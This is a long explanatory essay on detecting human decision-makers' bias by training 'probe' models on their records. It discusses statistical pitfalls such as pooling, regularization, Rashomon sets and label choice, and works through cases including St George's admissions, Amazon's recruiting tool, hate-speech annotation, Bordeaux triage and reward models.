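Pooling everyone's decisions can make one person's severe prejudice look trivial. Suppose ten managers each judge 100 men and 100 women. Nine accept half of the men and half of the women, while the tenth accepts half of the men and 10 per cent of the women. A single model trained on all ten managers' decisions will show a gap of 4 percentage points between the acceptance rates for men and women. If one of the other nine instead accepts 90 per cent of the women, the two prejudices cancel out and the gap disappears.

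A separate model for each manager would show the 40-point gap, but only if each manager had made enough decisions. If each had judged only 20 men and 20 women, the standard error of a fair manager's gap would be about 16 points, so a 20-point gap could easily arise by chance. The records must also show who made each decision, so this method wouldn't work for a panel that votes in private and records only the result.

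An inconsistent bias still affects the average scores. If a manager normally accepts 80 per cent of qualified applicants but refuses every woman on one day in five, the model will give every qualified woman a score of 0.64 instead of 0.8, because it cannot distinguish the days when the manager refused all women from the other days.

A rare bias is harder to find. If a bias affects one woman in a hundred and lowers her chance of acceptance by 50 points, the women's average falls by only half a point, which is well below the 2.2-point standard error of the gap in the earlier example with 1,000 applicants of each sex. An analyst could find such a bias only by knowing where to look and collecting more of the affected cases.

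### Biases with causes outside the records

Suppose an interviewer dislikes a certain accent, and having it lowers an applicant's chance of acceptance by 40 points. If 30 per cent of one ethnic group and 5 per cent of another have the accent, a model with no data on accent learns a 10-point difference between the groups. It applies this difference to every member of the first group, including the 70 per cent without the accent. A flip test then detects a real disadvantage but suggests the wrong cause. If the accent were equally common in both groups, the test would detect nothing. The model would look the same if the hidden cue were a legitimate one, such as the driving licence.

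Earlier stages of selection can hide bias at a later stage. The hiring panel in the worked example accepted 80 per cent of qualified men and 20 per cent of unqualified men, but only 60 per cent of qualified women and 10 per cent of unqualified women. Suppose a recruiter had first turned away many of the unqualified women, so that 80 per cent of the women who reached the panel were qualified, compared with half of the men. The panel would then accept 50 per cent of each sex. A flip test would reveal the panel's bias if the data included the skills test, but the panel's records would contain no evidence of the recruiter's bias.

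Biases such as fatigue are not necessarily connected with any group. Suppose a tired interviewer accepts 60 per cent of applicants in the morning and 40 per cent in the afternoon. If the data include the time of the interview, an analyst can change it from morning to afternoon in a case and see the model's score fall. Without the time, the model averages the two rates. Fatigue may also look like sexism in the model. If 70 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men come in the afternoon, their acceptance rates are 46 and 54 per cent. Anchoring, the influence of a number that someone has just seen, is similar. A model can learn that judges are influenced by the sentence a prosecutor asks for only if the records include the request.

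### Leaving out the sensitive attribute

Leaving sex out of the model made the gap disappear in the worked example. Rambachan and Roth (2019) point out in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that the measured bias can even change direction when other features reveal a person's group imperfectly. A model that isn't given race spreads the effect of biased decisions over everyone with the same recorded features.

Suppose police stop 900 white and 100 Black pedestrians in one neighbourhood, and 100 white and 900 Black pedestrians in another. They search all 100 Black people in the mostly white neighbourhood and 20 per cent of everyone else. Overall, they search 20 per cent of the white pedestrians and 28 per cent of the Black pedestrians. A model whose only input is the neighbourhood will predict a search rate of 28 per cent for the mostly white one and 20 per cent for the other. Its predictions average about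 27 per cent for white people and 21 per cent for Black people, which makes the police seem biased against white people.

### Simple models, penalties and small groups

A regression with a single coefficient for sex could make the earlier bias against women with career breaks look trivial, and it would fail to detect the bias in the famous university example. In that example, a logistic regression with one coefficient for the degree and one for sex gives everyone with the degree a score of 0.6 and everyone else 0.4, so its coefficient for sex is exactly zero.

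Regularization, a penalty that keeps a model's coefficients small, tends to shrink the gap most for small groups. In a least-squares model with a group indicator, a penalty of k times the square of its coefficient, and far more men than women, the result is approximately

learned gap = actual gap × n / (n + k)

where n is the number of women. With k = 50 and 1,000 women, the model learns 95 per cent of the gap. With 50 women, it learns only half, so a 20-point gap looks like 10 points. A decision tree that needs at least 100 cases for each rule could not learn a separate rule for those 50 women at all.

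More data helps with these problems. Li and colleagues warn that collecting more labels can make a model more biased if the labels are biased. That is a defect in a model meant to make decisions, but in a probe model it may mean that the model now copies the people who labeled the data more accurately.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can predict a panel's decisions about equally well and still show different gaps between men's and women's selection rates. Suppose a model gives 100 of the 1,000 women in a dataset a 49% chance of being accepted. If it predicted acceptance for all 100 instead of refusal, it would make about two fewer correct predictions out of 2,000, but the women's predicted selection rate would rise by 10 percentage points.

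Researchers call a set of models with nearly equal accuracy a Rashomon set. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found that a model chosen at random from such a set is usually much less fair than the fairest one in it. Their set contains every way of classifying the cases with acceptable accuracy, including some that no ordinary training method would produce. An analyst who trains a few models will therefore probably see a narrower range of fairness.

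Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, offer a way to calculate the range for a chosen type of model. Their algorithm searches for the smallest and largest gap among the models whose average loss stays below a limit:

minimise or maximise gap(f), subject to loss(f) ≤ ε

COMPAS's scores differed more between Black and white defendants than those of any model in a set of equally accurate models, so COMPAS was not a typical product of the data. An analyst could compare a probe model with equally accurate models in the same way. If the gap ranges from 2 to 20 points among those models, a single model with a gap of 15 points is weak evidence about the people whose decisions it was trained on.

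The range should be narrower for average scores than for yes-or-no decisions, because accurate models have average scores close to each group's acceptance rate. But models with the same average scores can still give different results on the flip test. If nearly all the Black applicants went to one school and nearly all the white applicants to another, one model might produce a 12-point gap from race and another might produce it from school. Their predictions would be almost identical, but only the first model's would change when the analyst flipped race.

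Random choices during training also affect a model's results. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six versions of a speech recognition model that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines these choices. For Black speakers, the group with the worst results, the spread between versions was 2.7 times as wide as the bootstrap interval from a single version. An interval that reflects only the choice of test cases can therefore be far too narrow.

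The analyst's decisions add to the uncertainty. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes earlier research in which different design and evaluation choices gave one model very different fairness scores, which would let someone pick a convenient result. Choosing the features, metric and threshold before looking at the gap makes it harder to pick results this way.

### Experiments on bias amplification

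A model amplifies bias when its predictions favour a group more than its training labels do. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) studied this in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, using standard collections of small images. They divided the images into a positive and a negative class, then created two artificial groups by inverting some of them. At one level of bias, they inverted 20 per cent of the positive images and 80 per cent of the negative ones. Whether an image was inverted therefore helped to predict its class, although inversion had nothing to do with what the image showed.

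Models trained on pictures of clothing did not amplify bias when the labels were unbiased or when image inversion predicted the class perfectly, but they consistently amplified it at levels of bias in between. On a harder set of images, both very small and very large models amplified bias more than medium-sized ones. Amplification also varied with the penalty on the model's weights. It was lowest at a penalty of 0.00052, while accuracy was highest at 0.00019, so the most accurate model does not always reproduce the bias most faithfully.

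Hall and colleagues found that amplification depends heavily on how easy the group is to recognise. Early in training, their models relied on inversion, which marked the group, because it was easier to detect than the class. When the researchers swapped the tasks, making the group harder to recognise, the models understated the bias at first. A table with a column for sex makes the group as easy to recognise as possible, so a probe model trained on it is at more risk of exaggerating bias. A model of photographs or essays could understate bias if the group is hard to recognise. Both predictions are extrapolations from experiments with artificial groups. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) treats the problem mathematically and finds that amplification depends on how model size, the regularisation penalty, group balance and label errors interact.

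Human decisions are usually inconsistent, which can greatly increase amplification. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on the 5,000 answers, and on two other sets of labels with the same small bias:

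| Training labels | "More sad" in the labels | "More sad" in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with a 3-point bias added | 53% | 53% |
| People's answers, 63 per cent of them correct | 53% | 65% |
| Random answers with a 3-point bias added | 53% | 100% |

If the labels are random, the faces don't help predict them, so the most accurate strategy is to always give the more common answer. When new participants studied the first group's answers instead, they chose "more sad" 55 per cent of the time, which was not significantly more often than the first group did.

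This bias was a general tendency, so comparing groups would not have revealed it. But the same mechanism can also widen gaps between groups, as in the earlier example where a threshold increased the gap between men and women from 10 points to 100.

### When noise helps to correct a bias

The conditions under which Cowgill found that an algorithm can remove bias depend on noise in the human decisions. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, sets them out in a model of hiring. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between a conventional and an unconventional applicant for an interview. The conventional one has a 30 per cent chance of passing and getting an offer, and the unconventional one has a 60 per cent chance. The recruiter prefers conventional applicants, but moods and distractions lead to the other choice in a share q of cases. The company records only who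 got an offer, and trains an algorithm to predict that. The scores are

unconventional: q × 0.6

conventional: (1 − q) × 0.3

If q is 40 per cent, the unconventional applicant scores 24 per cent and the conventional one 18 per cent, so the algorithm always picks the unconventional applicant. The recruiter's inconsistency worked like an accidental experiment that gave the better applicants enough chances to prove themselves. If q is 30 per cent, the scores are 18 and 21 per cent, and the algorithm never picks the unconventional applicant, which is worse than the recruiter, who sometimes did. In this example, the algorithm reverses the recruiter's preference only if q is above one third.

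A probe model would predict the recruiter's choices instead of the offers. With q at 40 per cent, it would score unconventional applicants at 40 per cent and conventional ones at 60 per cent, so it would keep the bias. Noise corrects the bias in Cowgill's model only because the label includes information about who passed the interview.

In hiring records, "accepted" often means that an applicant passed several stages with different decision makers. A model trained on final offers may therefore have a smaller gap between groups than the recruiter who chose whom to interview, or no gap at all. Cowgill makes the related point that an algorithm can give inexperience a negative weight and still help inexperienced applicants, if recruiters penalised them more.

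Cowgill tested an algorithm of this kind at a large company that was hiring software engineers. It was trained on several hundred thousand past applications to predict who would get an offer. Over about a year it scored some 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of an offer. A random half of these got an interview automatically, and the others went through the usual screening. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

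Applicants whom only the algorithm would have chosen were 14 per cent more likely to pass the interviews, and 18 per cent more likely to accept an offer, than those whom both the algorithm and the screeners would have chosen. The algorithm also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, and people without referrals or degrees from elite colleges. This is good evidence that a model trained on an organisation's past decisions can treat these groups better than its screeners do.

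The evidence that noise was the reason is much weaker. Cowgill reports that the largest benefits came from applicants whom screeners rarely chose but judged inconsistently. But the 2020 draft gives no figures for this, and its section on the role of noise is only a heading. The theory also assumes that recruiters had no useful information beyond the records, which is often false.

### The choice of label

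In the earlier example of biased judges, a model of outcomes favoured the group that the judges treated more harshly. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and show that it depends on which label the model predicts. Suppose half of the white applicants and half of the Black applicants would do well in an interview, and the records do not include interviews. Of those who would interview well, 80 per cent would be good employees, compared with 40 per cent of the others. A biased manager hires every white applicant, but only the Black applicants who interview well. If all the applicants have the same recorded features apart from race, a model will learn these scores:

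| What the model predicts | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Good performance, trained only on people who were hired | 60% | 80% |
| Being hired | 100% | 50% |
| Being hired and performing well, trained on everyone | 60% | 40% |

If the manager had hired everyone, 60 per cent of each group would have performed well. Rambachan and Roth prove that as a decision maker becomes more biased against a group, the model trained only on employees becomes more favourable to that group, while the other two models become less favourable.

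They checked this using the more than 350,000 New York police stops between 2008 and 2013 that included a search. They treated the officers' stated reasons for a stop as unrecorded information and simulated increasingly biased officers by raising the Black share of searches from 80 to 95 per cent. As the bias grew, a model trained to predict contraband among people searched put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while models of the other two labels put more of them there.

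Cowgill's experiment also used the third label in the table, and its model reduced bias. A model can do this while still inheriting some of the recruiter's bias. In the earlier example, if q falls from 45 to 40 per cent, the unconventional applicants' score falls from 27 to 24 per cent, so the model inherits some bias. But their score is still higher than the conventional applicants' 18 per cent, so the model's choices are less biased than the recruiter's.

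The theorem about predicting the decision itself matters most for probe models. It supports the claim that models inherit bias, and it holds even if the decision maker is inconsistent. But it compares the same decision maker at different levels of bias, with everything else unchanged, so it does not imply that a fair decision maker would produce a gap of zero. In the licence example, the fair interviewer produced a nonzero gap. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a model that includes the sensitive attribute.

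### Checks on whether the model has inherited the bias

An analyst can test a probe model by planting a known bias in a copy of the records. In the worked example, the panel accepted 35 per cent of the women. Changing a random fifth of those acceptances to refusals would lower the rate to 28 per cent, so the gap in the model's average scores should grow by 7 points. If it grows by only 1 point, the model could have missed a similar bias in the original decisions.

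The planted bias should resemble the one the analyst suspects, because a model might easily learn a bias against all women but miss one against women with career breaks. Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, planted two kinds of bias in nine datasets. The first gave favourable labels to some members of a chosen group. The second did the same and also gave unfavourable labels to some people outside the group. They then used six methods to correct the labels and tested the resulting models on both the altered and the original labels.

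The method that restored the most original labels barely improved the fairness of the resulting model. Because a procedure can get most labels right and still leave the bias in place, the analyst should check how much of the planted gap the model recovers, as well as whether it gets the direction right. In the census data, Yu and colleagues' models usually got the direction of the planted bias right but underestimated its size.

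The opposite check is to shuffle the sensitive attribute among the cases and retrain the model. Any gap that remains must be due to chance or to the training method. If many of 100 shuffles produce gaps as large as the real one, the real gap is not evidence of bias. Neither check can show whether the gap in the original records was fair, because a legitimate difference between the groups would produce the same results as bias.

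Training one model per decision maker avoids pooling their decisions. If there are too few decisions for separate models, a single model can include the decision maker's identity and let the effect of the sensitive attribute vary by decision maker. A few large gaps are likely to arise by chance. Among 100 fair managers, about five would have a gap that is significant at the 5 per cent level. Before drawing a conclusion about a manager with a large gap in one year's decisions, the analyst should therefore check for a similar gap in another year's.

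The analyst can also train several types of model, such as a logistic regression, a set of decision trees and a neural network, each with several random seeds. If they all have similar gaps, the result probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one algorithm. If only the more flexible models show a gap in the flip test, the bias may affect a particular combination of features. The analyst can plant a bias in that combination to test whether the simpler model would have missed it. If equally accurate models disagree for no clear reason, the range of their gaps reflects the uncertainty better than any single figure.

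## What the method has found in real decision records

### Admissions at St George's

In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and interviewed about a quarter of them. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, had written a program to choose whom to interview, both to save work and to make the choices more consistent. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) explains that he studied how staff chose applicants, then adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

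The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and people with non-European names got worse scores, whatever their academic record. The Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that investigated discrimination, found the school guilty in 1988. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race.

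A flip test exposed the program's bias. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls that in 1986, when he taught at the school, he asked an administrator to enter the same applicant twice. Lower scores were better. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which would have led to an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which would have led to a rejection. The test changed sex and race together, but the administrator told Collier that race counted much more heavily than sex.

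These facts establish that the program was biased, and Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven. The evidence that the panel was biased is less direct. Lowry and Macpherson conclude from the correlation that the program merely reflected bias already in the system. But a correlation of 0.9 leaves about a fifth of the variation in the panel's gradings unexplained, and the 60 applicants were only 3 per cent of the total. The program could have matched the panel that closely and still penalised applicants for their race somewhat more or less than the panel did. A better reason to suspect the panel is that Franglen was trying to copy its choices. He had little reason to make the program infer race from surnames unless that improved the match.

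Exam results provide some independent support for the finding that the initial selection undervalued non-white applicants. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, reports that 37 per cent of the school's non-white students had entered through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places, compared with 11 per cent of white students. Many non-white applicants had therefore got in on their grades after missing out in the ordinary round. However, these figures are from the years when the program was in use.

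Counting the students would not have revealed the problem. About 12 per cent of those at St George's had non-European names, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked better. Nobody could calculate selection rates by race, because nobody recorded applicants' race. The school scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had rejected. In 1990, at the Commission's request, the national admissions bodies began recording applicants' race.

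### Amazon's recruiting tool

Much less is known about Amazon's recruiting tool. The main source is a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on five people familiar with the project. Amazon's engineers began building the tool in 2014, and it gave applicants between one and five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

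Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* adds that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's college. Amazon edited the tool to treat such terms as neutral, but abandoned it by early 2017 because the company could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways.

These accounts give no selection rates for men and women, no error rates and no measure of how well the tool predicted real hiring decisions, so nobody outside Amazon can calculate a fairness metric or check whether the recruiters had the same bias. The tool may also have imitated the recruiters poorly. According to the Arab News (2018) version of the story, it was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down. A probe model that inaccurate would fail the basic check of comparing its predictions with the actual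 decisions. The case shows that a model can learn to penalise women from past applications, but it is weak evidence about whether the recruiters were biased.

### Labels for offensive language

Social media companies find abusive posts with classifiers trained on posts that human annotators have labelled. The labels record the annotators' judgements, so such a classifier can serve as a probe model of the annotators. Two studies from 2019 used this approach to look for bias against African American English, a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people.

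In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a logistic regression on each of five sets of labelled tweets. They applied the five models to 1.1 million tweets from users whose wording was typical of Black Americans and 14.5 million from users whose wording was typical of white Americans. These patterns of wording came from an existing language model trained on tweets whose locations had been matched to census data. The table gives the share of tweets that each model put in the main negative categories.

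| Who labelled the training tweets | Category | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Crowdworkers (2017) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Crowdworkers (2018) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Crowdworkers (2018) | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Researchers (2017) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| Researchers (2016) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
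| Activists (2016) | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The labels came from feminist and anti-racism activists chosen for their expertise, but the model trained on them flagged African American English almost twice as often. Davidson and colleagues infer that experts may have similar biases to crowdworkers. If so, expert panels would not be a safe source of reference labels for this task.

The table shows selection rates, which could differ because the tweets themselves differ. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared only tweets that contained a racial term many Black Americans use innocuously, and did the same for a common sexist insult. They conclude that the disparities mostly persisted but shrank. For example, the model trained on the 2018 labels classed tweets with the sexist insult as hate speech 2.7 times as often when they were in African American English.

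That ratio exaggerates the difference in treatment. The same model classed nearly all the other tweets with the insult as abusive, so more than 99 per cent of these tweets in each dialect fell into one of the two negative categories. This was also true of tweets with the racial term, and of the model trained on the 2017 crowdworkers' labels. When a tweet contained one of the words, its dialect mostly affected which negative category these two models put it in.

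The two words cannot explain the whole gap, however. The racial term appeared in 2.25 per cent of tweets in African American English and 0.15 per cent of the others, and the insult appeared in 1.7 per cent and 0.5 per cent respectively. Even if a model flagged every tweet containing them, they would add only about 3 percentage points to the gap. In the model trained on the 2017 crowdworkers' labels, the gap across both negative categories was about 14 points.

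The way researchers collected the tweets could explain some of the rest. To find enough abuse, they searched for particular words, which over-represented African American English in the 2017 crowdworkers' dataset. If a dataset includes tweets in a dialect only when they contain an insult, a model will associate the dialect's ordinary words with abuse. The search terms would then cause a gap even if the annotators labeled every tweet correctly.

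In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied the two crowdworker datasets with a neural network. They applied their models to tweets grouped by dialect and to tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey. The survey data addresses a weakness in the dialect comparison, because the words used to infer someone's race might be the same words that annotators find offensive. The model trained on the 2017 labels gave tweets by African American users in the survey an average probability of 20.0 per cent of being offensive, compared with 13.5 per cent for white users. This gap was smaller than the gap by dialect, where the figures were 38.7 and 18.5 per cent.

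Sap and colleagues also report false positive rates. Among tweets that the 2017 annotators had not considered offensive, the model labelled 46 per cent of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 per cent of those in white-aligned English. We can learn little about the annotators from these figures, because the rates are measured against the annotators' own labels. The model had probably exaggerated a pattern in those labels.

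### Telling annotators about dialect

To test the annotators directly, Sap and colleagues asked three groups of new crowdworkers to label 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text. The second also saw each tweet's apparent dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. The table gives their answers for the tweets in African American English.

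| Information given | "Yes" to "Could it offend anyone?" | "Yes" to "Does it offend you?" |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

When Sap and colleagues counted "maybe" as half a yes, both kinds of information significantly lowered ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly lowered ratings of whether it offended the rater personally.

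The experiment is better evidence about human judgement than a gap between dialects in a classifier's results. That gap comes from comparing different tweets, and tweets in one dialect might really contain more abuse. The experiment used the same tweets in every condition, so neither their content nor the search terms used to collect them can explain why the answers changed. A quirk of a model can't explain it either, because people gave the answers. The experiment also suggests a cause, which is that annotators misjudge phrases when they don't consider who is speaking.

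The experiment still doesn't show which answers were right. Some workers may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced once the instructions mentioned race, and three-quarters of the workers who took part were white. The effect also seems too small to explain the whole gap. Information about dialect cut the share of "yes" answers by about a fifth. A similar cut would lower the model's average for African American English from 38.7 to about 30 per cent, still well above the 18.5 per cent for white-aligned English. The remaining gap could reflect bias that a reminder does not remove, the way the tweets were collected, or a real difference in content. One possible way to narrow this down is to look for topics that are both associated with African American English and often labelled abusive, as Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020) did in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus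 with Structural Topic Modeling*.

### Emergency triage in Bordeaux

In Bordeaux, triage nurses score emergency patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, trained four language models to predict the nurses' scores from patients' records, then ran a flip test on the text by changing the patient's sex in the notes. *Cognitive biases in healthcare* (2025), a press release from the French medical research institute Inserm, reports that about 5 per cent of women's cases were rated less critical than identical men's cases and 1.8 per cent more critical. The bias was stronger with female nurses and weaker with experienced ones.

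*A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases* (2025) is a more detailed follow-up by the same researchers. They used 144,888 admissions to Bordeaux University Hospital, half to train a language model and half to test it. They left out conditions that affect only one sex. A separate language model rewrote each patient's notes as if the patient were the opposite sex. They repeated the test with 76,432 admissions to a hospital in Boston.

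| Change to the record | Less urgent | More urgent | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux, man to woman | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 points less urgent |
| Bordeaux, woman to man | 3.8% | 4.6% | 0.8 points more urgent |
| Boston, man to woman | 14.8% | 12.8% | 2.0 points less urgent |
| Boston, woman to man | 13.2% | 15.7% | 2.5 points more urgent |

Presenting a patient as a woman made a less urgent score about 1.1 percentage points more likely in Bordeaux and 2.2 points more likely in Boston, averaged over the two directions. An earlier version of the paper gave 2.1 per cent for Bordeaux, which is the sum of the two directions. It also projected more than 200,000 lower-urgency scores a year for women across France. The revised version roughly halves both figures and includes a warning that the projection is only an illustration.

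The effect is small. In Bordeaux, the average difference was 0.011 of a level on the five-level scale. Flipping the patient's sex changed 8.4 per cent of the predicted scores, but most of these changes cancelled out because many went in the opposite direction. The Boston result is less reliable because the notes came from discharge summaries, which doctors write after triage. The researchers removed sections that would not have been relevant at triage, but the remaining text could still contain information the nurse did not have.

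Guerra-Adames and colleagues made several checks on where the effect came from:

- **Pretraining.** A language model might bring in stereotypes from the internet text it learned from first. A smaller model trained only on the hospital's records showed almost the same asymmetry on one measure (1.0 point against 1.1) and a weaker one on another (0.4 against 1.0). The nurses' records therefore seem to account for much of the effect, though perhaps not all of it.
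- **The nurse's sex.** The effect appeared in cases that female nurses had handled and was close to zero for male nurses. A general stereotype in the model would not obviously produce this pattern. But the data contain far fewer cases from male nurses, so the estimates for them are less certain.
- **Removing sex.** In the Boston data, men's average predicted score was 0.033 levels more urgent than women's. After the researchers removed all signs of sex and retrained the model, the difference fell to 0.0005. The model's agreement with the nurses did not fall, so knowing a patient's sex added little to its predictions.
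- **Changing only the notes.** When the researchers deleted the field for sex and rewrote only the text, the predictions became more urgent by a net 10 points for men rewritten as women, and by 12 points for women rewritten as men. Sex cannot explain a large shift in the same direction both ways, so the rewriting probably changed something else. Only the difference of 2 points is evidence of an effect of sex.

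Rewriting notes without changing the patient's sex would be a useful extra check. In the main Bordeaux test, the results in the two directions roughly mirror each other, so rewriting seems to have caused less trouble there.

The researchers argue that differences in how ill men and women are cannot cause the effect, because each comparison keeps the medical details the same. But the nurses could see distress and hear tone of voice, which the records leave out. If men looked more unwell on average than women with the same notes, the flip test would find a gap even if the nurses ignored sex, as it did in the example of the fair interviewer and the unrecorded driving licence.

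Guerra-Adames and colleagues propose asking clinicians to assess the notes without knowing the patient's sex. This would help, but no one has yet done it with the Bordeaux records. The closest human evidence is a 2023 French survey, described in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *À l'hôpital, les préjugés ont la peau dure*, in which respondents assessed AI-generated images of eight patients with chest pain. They judged the case to be a life-threatening emergency 62 per cent of the time when the patient was a man and 49 per cent when the patient was a woman.

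The survey supports the direction of the Bordeaux finding, since the patients it showed differed mainly in appearance. It cannot confirm the size, because its 13-point gap comes from a single symptom judged from a picture, while the 1.1-point shift in Bordeaux covers all kinds of patient, with full notes. Respondents may also have reasoned that chest pain is more likely to mean a heart attack in a man, which would be statistical discrimination rather than prejudice.

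### Judges and mugshots

A probe model can also reveal an influence that nobody thought to test. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a model to predict from mugshots which defendants judges in a North Carolina county would jail. The photograph alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions. To find out what the model had picked up, they showed people pairs of faces that it scored differently and asked them to describe the difference. They found that judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well groomed or had fuller faces, and that race and other demographic characteristics did not explain the pattern.

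The study does not establish that appearance itself swayed the judges. A well-groomed defendant may also be more likely to have a home or a job, which a judge might learn about in court. Unlike the New York bail study, this study was not designed to measure how differently judges treat equally risky people of different races.

### Human ratings that train language models

The newest applications concern the people who rate AI systems' answers. Developers show annotators two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choice. They then use the reward model's scores to train a language model. Because the reward model already predicts human decisions, researchers can test it for bias without building a new model.

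Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English and checked how often the models still scored the preferred answer higher. Accuracy fell in all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 12.

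All 17 models also gave higher scores to the original answers than to the translated ones. But the translations may read awkwardly, since speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of similar ones at only 3 out of 5. Mire and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with 2,365 pairs of human-written texts. Six models gave significantly higher scores to the white mainstream version and nine to the African American version. The evidence that reward models score the dialect lower is thus much weaker than the evidence that they score it less accurately. Neither result isolates the annotators' influence, because some of the preferences in the test data came from assuming that a stronger AI model's answer was better than a weaker one's, rather than from human judgments.

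*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined opinions on controversial topics and found that reward models matched the views of several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. A reward model's bias can come from its annotators or from the existing language model that developers usually build it from, which has already learned from a huge amount of text.

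In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. One developer had trained two of the models on the same human preferences, starting one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "freedom". Across ten leading reward models, the Llama-based ones favoured words about achievement more than the Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships.

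If two models trained on the same annotations differ, the annotators cannot have caused the difference. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the original language models, and it persisted when they trained new reward models on identical data. These differences are in values, not between demographic groups, but they show a risk for any probe model built on a pretrained language model. An analyst can reduce the risk by starting from two or more different language models, or by training one from scratch, as the Bordeaux researchers did.

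### What each case established

| Case | Gap in the model | Evidence of its cause | Effect on practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| St George's | Large for one applicant; up to 60 lost interviews a year | Program fitted to the panel's choices | Program scrapped; national recording of race |
| Amazon | Reported, but no figures | None published | Tool abandoned |
| Offensive-language labels | About twice the rate for African American English in many categories | Experiment on annotators, explaining part of the gap | Proposed changes to labelling instructions |
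| Bordeaux triage | 1.1 points | Indirect checks on the model | Discussions about nurse training |
| Mugshots | Not a gap between demographic groups | Features named by people who compared faces | None reported |
| Reward models and dialect | 4 points of accuracy | None that separates annotators from other sources | None reported |

Only the work on offensive language tested a suspected cause by changing what people knew and measuring their decisions. This was easy to do because new annotators can read short texts under the same conditions as the original annotators. A similar experiment would be possible with triage notes, although the nurses would not have the patient in front of them.

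St George's and Amazon, the organisations that changed course, were both dealing with models meant to select real applicants. Scrapping such a model is easier than changing how people decide, and at St George's an outside body had the legal power to investigate. Models built only to study people have so far led mainly to proposals, such as the warning Yu and colleagues suggested for one member of the PhD admissions committee. Scrapping the models would not by itself have made Amazon's recruiters or St George's selectors any fairer. St George's also had to train its selectors and stop leaving any stage of selection to one person, as the Commission recommended.
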